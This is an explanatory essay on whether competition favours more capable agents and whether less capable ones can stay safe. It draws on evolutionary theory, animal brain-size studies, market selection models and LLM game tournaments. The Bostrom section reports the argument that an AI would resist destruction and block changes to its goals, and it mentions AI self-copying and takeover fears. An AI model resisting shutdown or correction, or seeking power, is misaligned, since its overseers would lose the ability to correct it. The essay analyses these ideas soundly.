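# Does growing intelligence decide which agents survive, and can less capable ones stay safe?

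## What does the question mean, and where does it come from?

An agent is anything that pursues goals by acting on its surroundings, such as an animal, a person, a firm, a state or an AI system. Agents differ in capability, which is how much they can get done across many tasks. Intelligence is the cognitive part of capability. A gorilla is stronger than a zookeeper, but the zookeeper can plan, build a fence and telephone for help, which makes her more capable. Biologists, philosophers and, more recently, AI researchers have asked what happens when agents of unequal capability share a world. Two claims recur in their answers.

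The competition claim is that rivalry favours agents whose capability keeps rising, so they make up a growing share of the population. The vulnerability claim is that an agent that falls behind cannot stay safe, because a more capable one will eventually displace or subordinate it. People who accept both tend to conclude that the only safe course is to keep becoming more capable. But the first claim is about population share and the second is about safety, so much of the evidence for one has no bearing on the other.

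### Selection compares rivals

The competition claim is about selection, the process by which some variants persist or leave more copies than others because of traits they pass on. The usual statement of what selection requires comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970), who reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions in *The Units of Selection*: individuals vary, the variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring tend to resemble their parents in how well they survive and reproduce. Suppose some beetles on a hillside are green and others brown, birds spot the brown ones more easily, and young beetles tend to have their parents' color. The hillside will fill with green beetles without anyone intending it.

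Lewontin left the mechanism of inheritance open, allowing for cultural transmission as well as genes. A lineage, a line of agents that inherit traits from earlier ones, can therefore be a species or a family of AI models in which each release builds on the data and methods of the one before.

The second condition concerns fitness, a variant's expected rate of persistence and copying in a given environment. Lewontin describes test-tube experiments by Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues in which a mutant strand of RNA replicated faster than the ordinary strand only when the mixture contained an inhibiting chemical. With the chemical, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the ordinary strand every 4.1. Without it, both doubled every minute. Capability could likewise give an agent a large advantage in one environment and none in another.

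The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007) pointed out in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* that Lewontin's wording is flawed because fitness itself need not be heritable, as long as the trait is. If tall people have more children than short people, and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller even if height no longer affects how many children people have. The competition claim therefore requires that rivals differ in capability, that the difference helps them last or multiply, and that their successors inherit the capability, which can't happen if a brilliant founder's firm closes when she retires.

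It is tempting to picture selection as a fight over scarce food. Lewontin denied that scarcity was necessary: two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster. Godfrey-Smith works through a case of this kind. Every individual, of type A or type B, eventually splits into two, but an A does so at one day old and a B at two days. The daily growth factor λ of each type solves the equation

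1 = Σ λ⁻ˣ l(x) m(x)

where l(x) is the chance of reaching age x and m(x) is the number of offspring at that age. For A this gives 1 = 2/λ, so λ = 2. For B it gives 1 = 2/λ², so λ = √2, or about 1.41. Start with a hundred newborns of each type. Ten days later there are 102,400 As and 3,200 Bs. The Bs have multiplied thirty-two times over, and their share of the population has dropped from half to about 3 percent.

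So a variant's share can fall under selection even while its numbers grow, because its rivals are growing faster. An economy that grows by 2 percent a year beside a neighbour growing by 8 is in B's position, and its citizens may be content. Whether B's numbers eventually fall too depends on things like the size of the dish. If the dish held only 200 cells, the same proportions would leave about six Bs, and one bad day could kill them all.

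It also matters who controls the copying. In breeder selection, or domestication, humans choose which variants reproduce, as shepherds did with sheepdogs. In ecosystem selection, no one controls the copying, and variants multiply as the open environment allows. Farm pigs that escape and breed in the woods are called feral, and people use the same word for AI systems that might come to copy themselves without permission. Both processes meet Lewontin's three conditions, but the philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that they can produce very different creatures, because a breeder may select for docility. They also criticise many older predictions about evolving machines for assuming that natural selection drives life towards greater intelligence. Lewontin's conditions include no such direction, so whether selection favours intelligence has to be established case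 by case.

### Goals and power

The vulnerability claim also needs a reason why the more capable party would harm the less capable one. Hatred would be reason enough, but the best-known argument doesn't depend on it. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and defends two theses about it.

The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A gifted chemist could work on medicines or on poisons, and Bostrom gives the example of an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows exceptions, since a very unintelligent system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal. The thesis is about which goals are possible, not which ones real systems are likely to have, so it counts against both the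 hope that a sufficiently intelligent agent must be kind and the fear that it must be greedy.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means. The sand-counter has to exist to count, so it has a reason to avoid destruction even if it places no value on its own life. It has a similar reason to stop anyone from giving it a new goal. Bostrom compares this to filling out a tax return. Hardly anybody feels a drive to do it, but people with all sorts of ambitions do it because trouble with the authorities would get in the way of most ambitions.

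Power-seeking, the most worrying of these shared means, is acquiring or keeping the ability to bring about many different outcomes, including by taking that ability from others. Saving money before deciding what to spend it on is a mild case, and a military coup is a severe one. The most extreme case is a singleton, a single decision-maker strong enough to prevent any rival from arising, such as a world government that owned every weapon and inspected every laboratory. A later section discusses several theorems intended to establish when power-seeking benefits an agent.

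### Why neither claim implies the other

Even if the competition claim is true, less capable agents may still be safe. A horse breeder who keeps only the fastest foals will get faster horses, and slow bloodlines will disappear from her stable. She cannot outrun any of them, but this doesn't endanger her because she isn't competing with them. Similarly, AI developers might compete to build ever more capable systems while the people who choose among those systems stay safe. Even a competitor may come to no harm, as the Bs in the broth show. To conclude that losing a competition makes an agent unsafe, we must also assume that the winners need what the losers have or will use their lead against them.

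The vulnerability claim could hold even if the competition claim is false and capability usually brings no advantage in survival. Bostrom's argument needs only one powerful agent with a goal that requires resources, without any population, copying or rivals. Boudry and Friederich accordingly treat instrumental convergence and natural selection as separate reasons to fear AI, and discuss only the second.

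People and their livestock make up more than 96 percent of the mass of all mammals, by Boudry and Friederich's figure, and the survival of gorillas now depends on human decisions. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the prospect of humans ending up in the same position the "gorilla problem". The human case is a serious precedent for the vulnerability claim, but it is weak evidence for the competition claim, because a single lineage that pulled far ahead can endanger all the others even if greater intelligence doesn't usually help a lineage survive.

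### What can happen to the less capable party

"Safe" and "not safe" are too coarse for what follows. A party that has fallen behind could meet any of six fates.

| Fate | What it means for the less capable party | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No members remain | The great auk, which hunters killed off in the nineteenth century |
| Displacement to the margins | It survives only where the stronger party does not want the room | Mountain gorillas on slopes above farmland |
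| Subordination | It survives on terms that the stronger party sets for its own ends | Dairy cows |
| Safe dependence | It survives and fares tolerably, although it could not prevent the stronger party from harming it | A cat in a kind household |
| Coexistence on equal terms | Neither side can dictate to the other, despite the gap in capability | A small nuclear-armed state beside a large one |
| Continued control | It still directs the more capable party, or can stop it | A company board that can dismiss engineers who know far more than its members do |

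The vulnerability claim predicts one of the top three rows. A lasting case from any of the bottom three counts against it. The cat, a safe dependent, is still in a weaker position than the board, because her safety depends on what her owners are like.

Arguments in this area often establish less than people take from them. If a stronger party benefits from keeping a weaker one alive, that is a reason to doubt that the weaker one will go extinct, but not to doubt that it will be subordinated. Farmers benefit from keeping cows, for example, and the cows are still subordinate. Cattle have done very well by the measure of fitness, which counts how many there are and doesn't measure how they live. The boundary between subordination and safe dependence is also blurred, because people disagree about what counts as faring tolerably, and a riding horse could sit on either side of it. A party may also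 spend a century in one row and then move to another when the stronger side's needs change.

### Butler, Turing and Good

The question is almost as old as Darwin's theory. In June 1863, less than four years after *On the Origin of Species*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter signed "Cellarius" by Samuel Butler, who later became a novelist. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, Butler (1863) observed that machinery had advanced from the lever to the engines of the steamship *Great Eastern* faster than any animal or plant could. He suggested that machines are selected by their usefulness to man, as living things are by natural selection, which effectively makes people the breeders of machines. He concluded that people were creating their own successors, and that man would eventually be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man".

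Butler expected the machines to be kind masters because they would need people to build, feed and repair them, just as people need their animals. He thought this shared interest made the two inseparable, but the dependence would be complete only until machines could reproduce by themselves. He thought that might one day happen, since people had an interest in bringing it about. (A later section covers whether being needed protects anyone.) The comparison with animals is less reassuring than it looks, because the animals he described as well treated include sheep, which people eat, and he had to add that machines cannot eat us. He ended by calling for the immediate destruction of every machine, which makes it hard to know how seriously he meant any of it. In his 1872 novel, *Erewhon*, he presents the comfortable future as other people's opinion, and the fictional writer of a treatise on machines,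 whom he quotes at length, calls it dishonourable.

Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, considered a different fate. In *Can digital computers think?*, a talk for BBC radio, Turing (1951) said that a thinking machine might think better than its makers. "Then where should we be?" he asked, in a passage that Wilks (2019) reproduces in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*. Turing thought that "even if" people could keep the machines subservient, perhaps by "turning off the power at strategic moments", the species would feel greatly humbled.

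The idea of runaway improvement comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) reasoned that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that the result would be either utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled matters. He thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people. Good (1965) developed the idea further in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defined such a machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human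 intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to explain how to keep it under control.

In Good's argument, each machine designs a more capable one, so capability keeps rising without rivals or selection. Good was hopeful about this and opened the paper by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early, though he granted that people might become redundant.

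Good later changed his mind. In 1998 he wrote a biographical note, in the third person, for an award from the IEEE Computer Society. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat found the note and prints a passage from it in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. In that passage, Good quotes his old opening sentence and suspects that "survival" should now read "extinction". He thought international competition made it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings. In the note, states race to build the machines, and everyone ends up at the mercy of something more capable.

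## Have more intelligent species survived longer?

If intelligence helps species survive, the history of life should show it, because species have been surviving and dying out for hundreds of millions of years. Biologists can't test the intelligence of extinct species, so they mostly measure brains. Large animals have large brains regardless of how intelligent they are, so the usual measure is relative brain size. Researchers plot brain mass against body mass for many species on logarithmic scales, fit a line, and record how far each species lies above or below it. Species above the line tend to innovate and use tools more often, so the measure is a usable but rough proxy for intelligence.

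### Larger brains and longer lives

The main argument that brains help survival is the cognitive buffer hypothesis, which holds that a large brain helps an animal survive by letting it change its behaviour, as when a parrot whose usual fruit has failed finds something else to eat. Sol, Székely and colleagues (2007), in *Big-brained birds survive better in nature*, tested this on 303 wild populations of 224 bird species, from the poles to the tropics. They compared brain size relative to body size with the share of adults that die each year, allowing for similarities between related species and between populations from the same region. Species with relatively larger brains had lower mortality. The result held under three methods of correcting for body size, though the team thought only one of them worked properly.

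*Big brains better for birds* (Harvard Gazette, 2007) illustrates the finding with birds that all weigh about a pound. Some cockatoos of that weight have half-ounce brains, and between 6 and 12 percent of cockatoos die each year. Willow ptarmigan and spruce grouse have brains of around a tenth of an ounce, and about 35 and 50 percent of them die each year. If the risk stays constant, an adult's average remaining life in years is roughly one divided by the yearly death rate, or ten years at 10 percent and two years at 50 percent. These birds also differ in many other ways, so the comparison is a better guide to the direction of the relationship than to its strength.

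Minias and Podlaszczuk (2017), in *Longevity is associated with relative brain size in birds*, instead used the longest recorded lifespans of 384 bird species. They controlled for body mass, clutch size, incubation time, latitude, the number of birds recorded, and whether the lifespan record came from captivity. Larger brains were still associated with longer lifespans, though the correlation was fairly weak.

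Flexible behaviour should matter most in unfamiliar places. Sol, Duncan and colleagues (2005) studied how birds fare in new environments in *Big Brains, Enhanced Cognition, and Response of Birds to Novel Environments*, and later researchers cite it as evidence that larger brains help. Yirka (2012) writes in *Researchers find animals with bigger brains less prone to extinction* that Joshua Amiel, Reid Tingley and Richard Shine reported a similar advantage for amphibians and reptiles released outside their native range.

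But a long-lived animal doesn't necessarily belong to a long-lived lineage. Suppose a share d of adults dies each year and each adult contributes r young that live to join the adults. The population then multiplies each year by

λ = 1 − d + r

A cockatoo population with d = 0.1 and r = 0.1 and a grouse population with d = 0.5 and r = 0.5 both hold steady at λ = 1. The grouse replace themselves faster, but we can't tell from the death rates which population will still exist in a million years. *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats* points out that grouse also live all year in cold, seasonal habitats, where large-brained birds are unusually common. A large brain is therefore only one way to survive a hard winter.

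### What a brain costs

The human brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's mass but uses nearly 20 percent of its energy, about twelve times as much per gram as the rest of the body. An animal can't reduce its brain's energy use when food is scarce, so it has to find more food or use less energy elsewhere, often by reproducing less.

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which Alexander Kotrschal and his colleagues bred guppies for large or small brains. The large-brained lines had 19 percent fewer offspring. If large brains brought no benefit and the two types began in equal numbers, the large-brained type would make up only about 11 percent of the population after ten generations. Large brains can spread only where their benefits offset losses like this.

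Mammals with larger brains also tend to live at lower population densities. *Survival of the thickest*, from the British Ecological Society, compares a monkey and an ape with the same average body weight, 11 kilograms, and the same diet. The Barbary macaque has a 95-gram brain and lives at about 36 animals per square kilometre. The siamang, a gibbon, has a 123-gram brain and lives at about 14. Fewer animals in the same area means a smaller population, which a disease or a bad year can more easily wipe out.

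### Mammals in danger and mammals already gone

These costs might explain why mammals with larger relative brains are more likely to be endangered, a result that surprised many biologists. Abelson (2016) reported it in *Brain size is correlated with endangerment status in mammals*, which compared the relative brain size of several hundred living mammal species with their status on the Red List, the international register of threatened species. Small mammals with large brains seemed to fare worst, as Stanford University reported in *Brain size might put mammals at extinction risk, Stanford research shows*. Four years earlier, Abelson had told a conference the opposite about small mammals. Among 147 North American species, those under 10 kilograms with large relative brains were less likely to be on the Red List, according to Scientific American's *Mostly the Big-Brained Survive*. Because the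 correlation changed sign between the two samples, its causes need closer study.

Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues (2016) studied 474 species in *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals*. They used path analysis, which separates a trait's direct effects from those it has through other traits. They drew many diagrams of arrows between traits, each predicting that certain traits would be unrelated once others were held fixed, and discarded the diagrams whose predictions didn't match the data. In the remaining diagrams, body size and brain size each had effects of their own. Larger brains went with longer pregnancies and later weaning, and both went with a worse Red List status. A species that takes years to raise one infant can't easily replace animals that hunters kill.

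Once the team had accounted for slow reproduction and population density, brain size had no clear effect. They estimated it at 0.41 on the model's scale of extinction risk, with a 95 percent interval from −1.07 to 2.11, so the effect could be a benefit or a harm. Among primates, however, larger brains were still associated with greater extinction risk after these adjustments. The team criticised Abelson for leaving out the other traits. They also noted that large brains don't seem to endanger birds, perhaps because mothers in many species have help feeding the chicks, so a larger brain need not slow reproduction.

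The evidence so far concerns only living species. Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues (2022), in *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction*, compared 291 living mammal species with 50 that died out between about 115,000 and 500 years ago, when the climate swung sharply and people spread across the world. The living species had brains 83 percent larger than extinct ones of the same body size. The gap was 53 percent when the team allowed for differences between orders, such as carnivores and primates, and 14 percent when they allowed for the whole family tree. The gap shrinks because whole groups of small-brained animals, such as the giant ground sloths, vanished together, and a group can share many weaknesses besides a small brain. Body mass was the most important factor, but adding brain size improved the team's predictions of which species had died out.

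Abelson later studied 224 species of carnivore that lived between 40 million and 12,000 years ago. Species with larger brains relative to their body size were much less likely to go extinct in a given period, except among the heaviest tenth of species, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores*. Abelson thinks people have since changed what it takes to survive. ScienceAlert quotes him as saying there is "no cognitive solution" for an animal whose forest is being bulldozed.

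The bulldozer explanation fits the path analysis badly. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues found the penalty for slow reproduction among 228 species that people hunt or otherwise exploit. They found no such pattern among 40 species threatened by habitat loss alone, though 40 is too few to rule it out. Human hunters alone also can't explain why large-brained mammals are more at risk now, because the mammals in the study by Dembitzer and colleagues faced human hunters too. Perhaps clever animals could learn to avoid people with spears, but learning helps less against guns and year-round hunting. It may also matter that a place on the Red List is a forecast of extinction, whereas the sloths are already extinct.

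### The horseshoe crab's record

Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, argues that general intelligence, the flexible ability to solve many kinds of problems, has no proven survival value. He measures success by how long a lineage lasts, because he thinks measuring it by technology or control favours humans. Horseshoe crabs go back about 450 million years and *Homo sapiens* about 300,000, so the crabs have lasted roughly 1,500 times as long. Cyanobacteria, which have no brain, go back at least 2.7 billion years.

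Horseshoe crabs are a group of species, while *Homo sapiens* is a single species, so their ages aren't directly comparable. It would be fairer to compare the whole group with mammals, which already lived alongside the dinosaurs, or to compare *Homo sapiens* with a single species of horseshoe crab. In another sense the two lineages are equally old, since people also descend from animals that were alive 450 million years ago. Horseshoe crabs have kept much the same body for all that time, which shows that an animal can do very well without general intelligence. That is a good reason to doubt that evolution must lead to general intelligence, but it doesn't show that acquiring intelligence shortens a lineage's life.

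Klotz also picks his examples from the survivors. Suppose there were once 10,000 simple groups, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of lasting 400 million years, and two intelligent groups, each with a 1 in 10 chance. On average, ten simple groups would last that long, and there would be an 81 percent chance that neither intelligent group did. Anyone looking at the survivors would probably see only simple creatures, even though intelligence had made survival a hundred times likelier. Klotz acknowledges this bias, but replies that some simple lineages have at least shown that they can last, which no generally intelligent one has yet done. Studies can avoid the bias by also counting the animals that did not survive. Abelson did this with carnivores, and Dembitzer and colleagues did it with mammals. In both cases, those with larger brains fared better.

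Klotz's argument from mass extinctions does consider the species that died out. The asteroid impact 66 million years ago wiped out about 76 percent of species. The survivors tended to be small, to eat many kinds of food, and to burrow or live in water. Mammal brains grew larger only afterwards, as mammals moved into the places the dinosaurs had left. In the extinction 252 million years ago, which killed about 81 percent of marine species, small and unspecialised animals again did best. Klotz adds that palaeontologists' lists of what helped species survive don't include intelligence.

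That absence would be stronger evidence if the palaeontologists had measured intelligence and found no effect, but Klotz cites no study of the asteroid extinction that did so. He also grants that no animal alive at the time was intelligent enough to foresee an asteroid, let alone deflect one. We can therefore learn from the mass extinctions that modest differences in intelligence mattered little compared with body size and diet when food ran out, but not how a species with telescopes and grain stores would have fared.

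Klotz argues that only general intelligence creates threats to the survival of the species that has it, which he calls the existential risk paradox. People took about 290,000 years to invent farming and another 10,000 to invent nuclear weapons. Other animals can ruin themselves too, as reindeer do when they eat all the plants on an island, but that kills one herd and the species survives. Klotz thinks the best objection to his view is that intelligence can also prevent extinction. He answers that people seem to create dangers faster than they learn to control them. He may be right, but the evidence comes from a single species, which hasn't died out. Even if he is right, a weapon that eventually kills everyone may first help its owners defeat their neighbours, so the competition claim could still hold for a while.

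How long a lineage lasts is also the wrong measure for the vulnerability claim. Horseshoe crabs may belong to a more durable lineage than humans, but people still catch them for bait. If humans died out in a thousand years, Klotz would have his negative result, but the species humans had wiped out by then would still be extinct.

Klotz acknowledges that persistence is only one measure of success, and that 300,000 years is too short to show that intelligence is harmful. He also allows that people pass on knowledge through culture much faster than genes can change, and might learn to manage the dangers they create. He calls the comparison with artificial intelligence imperfect, because machines differ from animals in how they reproduce and what they consume. He concludes that the survival value of general intelligence is an open question, and the evidence supports that conclusion.

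### Why the human case is weak evidence for a law

Across the animal studies, intelligence looks like other traits that take a lot of resources to maintain. It helps where conditions change, where a change of behaviour can solve the problem, and where an animal lives long enough to use what it has learned. In stable surroundings it is mostly a burden. Insects, with fewer than a million neurons, have diversified into about 200 times as many species as mammals. Intelligence usually affects survival less than body size does, and in some samples its effect reverses.

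Human dominance is extreme, but it is a single case, and intelligence wasn't enough to produce it quickly. By Klotz's figures, there were perhaps a few hundred thousand people 70,000 years ago, after the species had existed for some 230,000 years. There are now more than eight billion. Brains didn't grow to match, so much of the difference must come from things that built up later, such as tools, farming and writing. If intelligence reliably led to dominance, we would expect other clever animals to be at least partly dominant. But chimpanzees and orangutans are endangered, and the Neanderthals, whose brains were about as large as ours, are extinct.

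It is still possible that intelligence does little for a species until it can store and build on what earlier generations learned, and that beyond that point it nearly always wins. The human record fits that idea, but it fits equally well with the idea that most species that reach that point destroy themselves or die out while still rare, and that ours was lucky. We can't infer from our own survival how often the others fail, because only a species that survived could ask the question.

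## Does competition reward the more capable agent?

Comparing animal species can't settle whether competition rewards the more capable agent, because species differ in too many ways besides intelligence. Economists and game theorists can build models in which rivals differ only in how well they reason. More recently, researchers have put AI agents of unequal capability into the same contest and measured how much each one won.

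### Accurate beliefs and patience

The economist Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that a firm survives if it makes a profit, whatever the reason for that profit. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) begins with a passage in which he wrote, "Realized profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success and viability." If it rains, a shopkeeper who ordered umbrellas because of a dream stays in business, and so does one who studied the forecast. Over many seasons, though, the forecast should be right more often than the dreams. Economists therefore came to expect markets to move money towards people with accurate beliefs, an idea they call the market selection hypothesis.

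Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, worked out when this happens. They began with complete markets, in which people can buy a claim that pays out on any possible event, such as a dry May followed by a wet June. In such a market, only the accuracy of a person's beliefs and her discount factor determine whether she survives in the long run. Her attitude to risk makes no difference. The discount factor measures how much she values spending next year compared with spending now, so patient people have higher discount factors and save more.

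A companion paper by Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, gives a formula for the case where each period's outcome is an independent draw from fixed probabilities. Trader i has a survival index

sᵢ = log βᵢ − Σ p(x) log( p(x) / pᵢ(x) )

where βᵢ is her discount factor, p(x) is the true probability of outcome x, and pᵢ(x) is the probability she gives it. The sum is the relative entropy of her beliefs. It is zero if they are correct and grows as they get worse. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes, which means that her consumption shrinks towards nothing.

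Suppose a bent coin lands heads 60 percent of the time. Ada knows this, while Ben thinks the coin is fair. Each starts with $100 and stakes all of it every round, divided between heads and tails in proportion to their beliefs, so Ada puts $60 on heads and Ben puts $50. Whoever backed the actual result shares the $200 in proportion to the winning stakes. After heads, Ada has $109.09 and Ben has $90.91. After tails, she has $88.89 and he has $111.11. Each head therefore multiplies the ratio of her wealth to his by 1.2, and each tail multiplies it by 0.8. The average gain in the logarithm of that ratio is

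0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020

per round, which is exactly the relative entropy of Ben's beliefs. It is a small edge, and after ten rounds Ben is still ahead 37 percent of the time. But the gains add up. After 500 rounds Ada's typical lead is more than 20,000 to 1, and Ben is ahead only about one time in eighty.

Now suppose Ada stakes 94 percent of her wealth each round and spends the rest, while Ben stakes 97 percent and spends 3 percent. Ben's thrift gains him ln(0.97/0.94), or about 0.031 per round, which is more than the 0.020 he loses through bad judgement. Ben now wins, and after 500 rounds he typically has about 280 times as much money as Ada. The market price of a claim on heads is an average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their money, so it drifts towards Ben's 50 percent and stays wrong.

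So even in the case most favourable to the hypothesis, intelligence is only part of what competition selects for. Ada isn't making a mistake by spending more. She may prefer a good dinner now to a fortune later, and she couldn't conclude from what she knows about coins that this preference is wrong.

Nobody robs the loser either. In the version without spending, Ben accepts every bet and thinks the odds are good. He could protect himself without learning anything about coins by dividing his stake according to the market prices instead of his own opinion. His share of the wealth would then be the same after heads as after tails. Investors who buy an index fund do something similar. A less capable trader can therefore keep his share of the wealth by copying the market, provided that prices are public, he saves as much as the others do, and nobody can simply take his money.

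All real markets are incomplete to some degree, meaning that people can't buy claims on some events. For example, in a town where nobody sells insurance against losing a job, a woman who greatly exaggerates that risk may save so much that she ends up richer than a neighbour who judges it correctly, because the neighbour has no way to bet against her mistake. Blume and Easley show that in incomplete markets, attitudes to risk can affect who survives, and the market selection hypothesis fails.

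Even in complete markets, bad forecasters don't always lose out. In *Market Selection*, Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2009) found that they do if there is a limit on how much the economy has to share out, or on how strongly people dislike proportional losses, but that the result doesn't extend much further. According to *Market selection in large economies* (2019), attitudes to risk matter again when a market contains a vast number of tiny traders, since any one of them can grow enormously relative to her starting size.

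### Working out what rivals want

A rival, unlike a coin, might change its behavior because someone has predicted it. In early models, though, the ability to reason about other players was often not a clear advantage. In a model that Dale Stahl published in 1993, simple players who happened to have the right habit survived alongside players who worked out what to do. Similarly, a driver who keeps to the right out of habit is as safe as one who works out each day which side the other drivers will choose. If working it out takes any effort, the driver who relies on habit does slightly better.

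Robalino and Robson (2016), in *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication*, reached the opposite conclusion for a world in which new situations keep arriving. In their model, players take turns choosing branches of a tree, and each path leads to an outcome. Each player knows how much she likes each outcome but not how much the others do. Naive players learn by trial and error what works in each game. Sophisticated players watch what others choose, infer what they want, and use this knowledge in new games.

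The sophisticated player's advantage comes from how quickly the number of games grows. A small tree with four endings and 20 possible outcomes to place on them gives 20⁴, or 160,000, different games. To predict another player in all of them, the sophisticated player only needs to know which outcome she prefers in each of 190 pairs. Adding a 21st outcome creates 34,481 new games but only 20 new pairs. The naive player has to start again in each new game, while the sophisticated player has a few more preferences to learn.

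Robalino and Robson prove that if new outcomes arrive at an intermediate rate, sophisticated players who also respond optimally to what they have learned take over the whole population. This holds even if sophistication lowers a player's payoff by a small fixed amount in every game. The rate matters because even sophisticated players could not keep up if new outcomes arrived too quickly, and naive players would have time to learn every game by practice if outcomes arrived too slowly.

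They illustrate the difference with vervet monkeys. When two groups are fighting, a monkey on the losing side sometimes gives the alarm call for a leopard, and everyone runs for the trees. The monkey may understand that the others fear leopards, or it may once have given the call by accident during a fight, found that it worked, and kept doing it. A monkey that understands the fear and one that has only learned that the call works do equally well in that situation. Their results would differ only if the fight moved to a place with a new danger and a different alarm call.

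This fits the animal evidence, in which larger brains helped mainly where conditions changed. Sophistication may even save resources in such places. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* argues that one flexible strategy for many kinds of interaction can use fewer resources than a separate simple rule for each. The model is still a narrow test of intelligence, since its sophisticated players have only one extra skill and face new outcomes only within a game whose structure never changes.

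### The Red Queen effect

The value of a given level of capability also depends on how capable the rivals are. Suppose Ben studies the coin and concludes that it lands heads 55 percent of the time. Against Cal, who still thinks it is fair, he gains about 0.015 in log wealth each round and would eventually own nearly all the wealth. Then Ada joins the game, and Ben starts losing to her by 0.005 a round. His judgment of the coin is as good as before, but he now has to improve it to keep his position.

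Biologists call this the Red Queen effect. Leigh Van Valen took the name in 1973 from the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. He wanted to explain why old lineages seemed as likely to go extinct as young ones. He proposed that a species' enemies and competitors keep evolving too, so past success gives no lasting protection. If gazelles become faster, only faster cheetahs catch them, and after a thousand generations both animals run much faster but the cheetahs eat about as often as before.

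This is the most direct support for the idea that an agent has to keep becoming more capable, but it depends on there being further to run. Once Ada, Ben and Cal all know that the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, a cleverer player gains nothing. The race continues only where the thing to be predicted or outrun keeps changing, as it does when share traders try to guess what other traders will do. (The next section asks whether such a race would favour agents that want intelligence for its own sake.)

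A tortoise doesn't need to outrun its predators, because it has a shell. A gazelle that falls behind is in danger because speed is its only protection. So whether a less capable party has to keep up depends on what other protection it has.

### AI agents in games of cooperation

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also play these games. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments in which agents that scored well left more copies of themselves. The agents played the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

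Most of the tournaments began with 24 agents, two copies of each of twelve strategies. Ten strategies were short computer programs, and the other two were language models, one from Google's Gemini family and one from OpenAI. Every agent played every other agent. The researchers then multiplied the number of copies of each strategy by the square of its score relative to the average, so a strategy that scored 20 percent above average grew by 44 percent. They then scaled the total back to 24 and repeated the process until they had a fifth population.

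Each match lasted an unpredictable number of rounds, and the researchers varied the chance that it would end after each one. This chance determines whether cooperating scores higher than defecting. For example, a player might face Tit for Tat, a program that cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. If the match continues with probability w after each round, the player can expect 3/(1 − w) points from always cooperating and 5 + w/(1 − w) from always defecting. With a 10 percent chance of ending, w is 0.9, so cooperation scores 30 points and defection 14. With a 75 percent chance, cooperation scores 4 points and defection about 5.3.

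| Models | Chance of ending after each round | Gemini agents at the end | OpenAI agents at the end | Most numerous strategy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 10% | 2 | 2 | Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, a short program (6) |
| Older | 25% | 2 | 2 | Tit for Tat (3) |
| Newer | 10% | 2 | 3 | Bayesian program (7) |
| Newer | 25% | 2 | 2 | None; every strategy kept 2 |
| Newer | 75% | 16 | 0 | Gemini (16) |
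| Newer, with a random player added in each phase | 10% | 3 | 2 | Bayesian program and a forgiving Tit for Tat (4 each) |

When matches were likely to end immediately, Gemini cooperated on only 2 percent of its moves and grew from 2 agents to 16, while OpenAI's model cooperated on 96 percent and died out. Their average scores over the tournament were close, at 2.21 and 2.17 points a move. OpenAI's model died out because it scored below its rivals' average in the early phases, and the copying rule magnified the difference. The only other survivor was a version of Tit for Tat that opens by defecting, which ended with 8 agents.

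In the longer matches, a simple Bayesian program did better than either of the newer models. It assigns a probability to each of four strategies its opponent might be using, updates these probabilities after every move, and plays the best reply to the most likely strategy. It can do nothing else, whereas a language model can also write essays and code. The researchers then set up a population with four agents each of the program, a random player, and models from three companies. The program and Gemini each finished with 6 agents, Anthropic's Claude with 5 and OpenAI's model with 3.

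Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each of the main conditions only once, so changes of one or two agents may be luck. They write that the older OpenAI model lost ground at 25 percent, but their population table shows it steady at two agents. The tournaments also weren't designed to match strong models against weak ones. The older and newer models never played each other, and the researchers considered the two companies' models in each generation roughly equivalent. Gemini's victory shows that adapting to the length of the game can matter a lot, but OpenAI's model may have lost because it tended strongly to cooperate, not because it was less capable.

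More reasoning doesn't always bring higher winnings, either. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven agents play a public goods game. In each of 15 rounds, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pool, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally. In a group of seven, an agent gets back only about 0.23 tokens for each one it contributes, so keeping everything is the best selfish choice. But if everyone does that, they all end up with less than if everyone had contributed. Each round, agents also chose whether to join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish each other.

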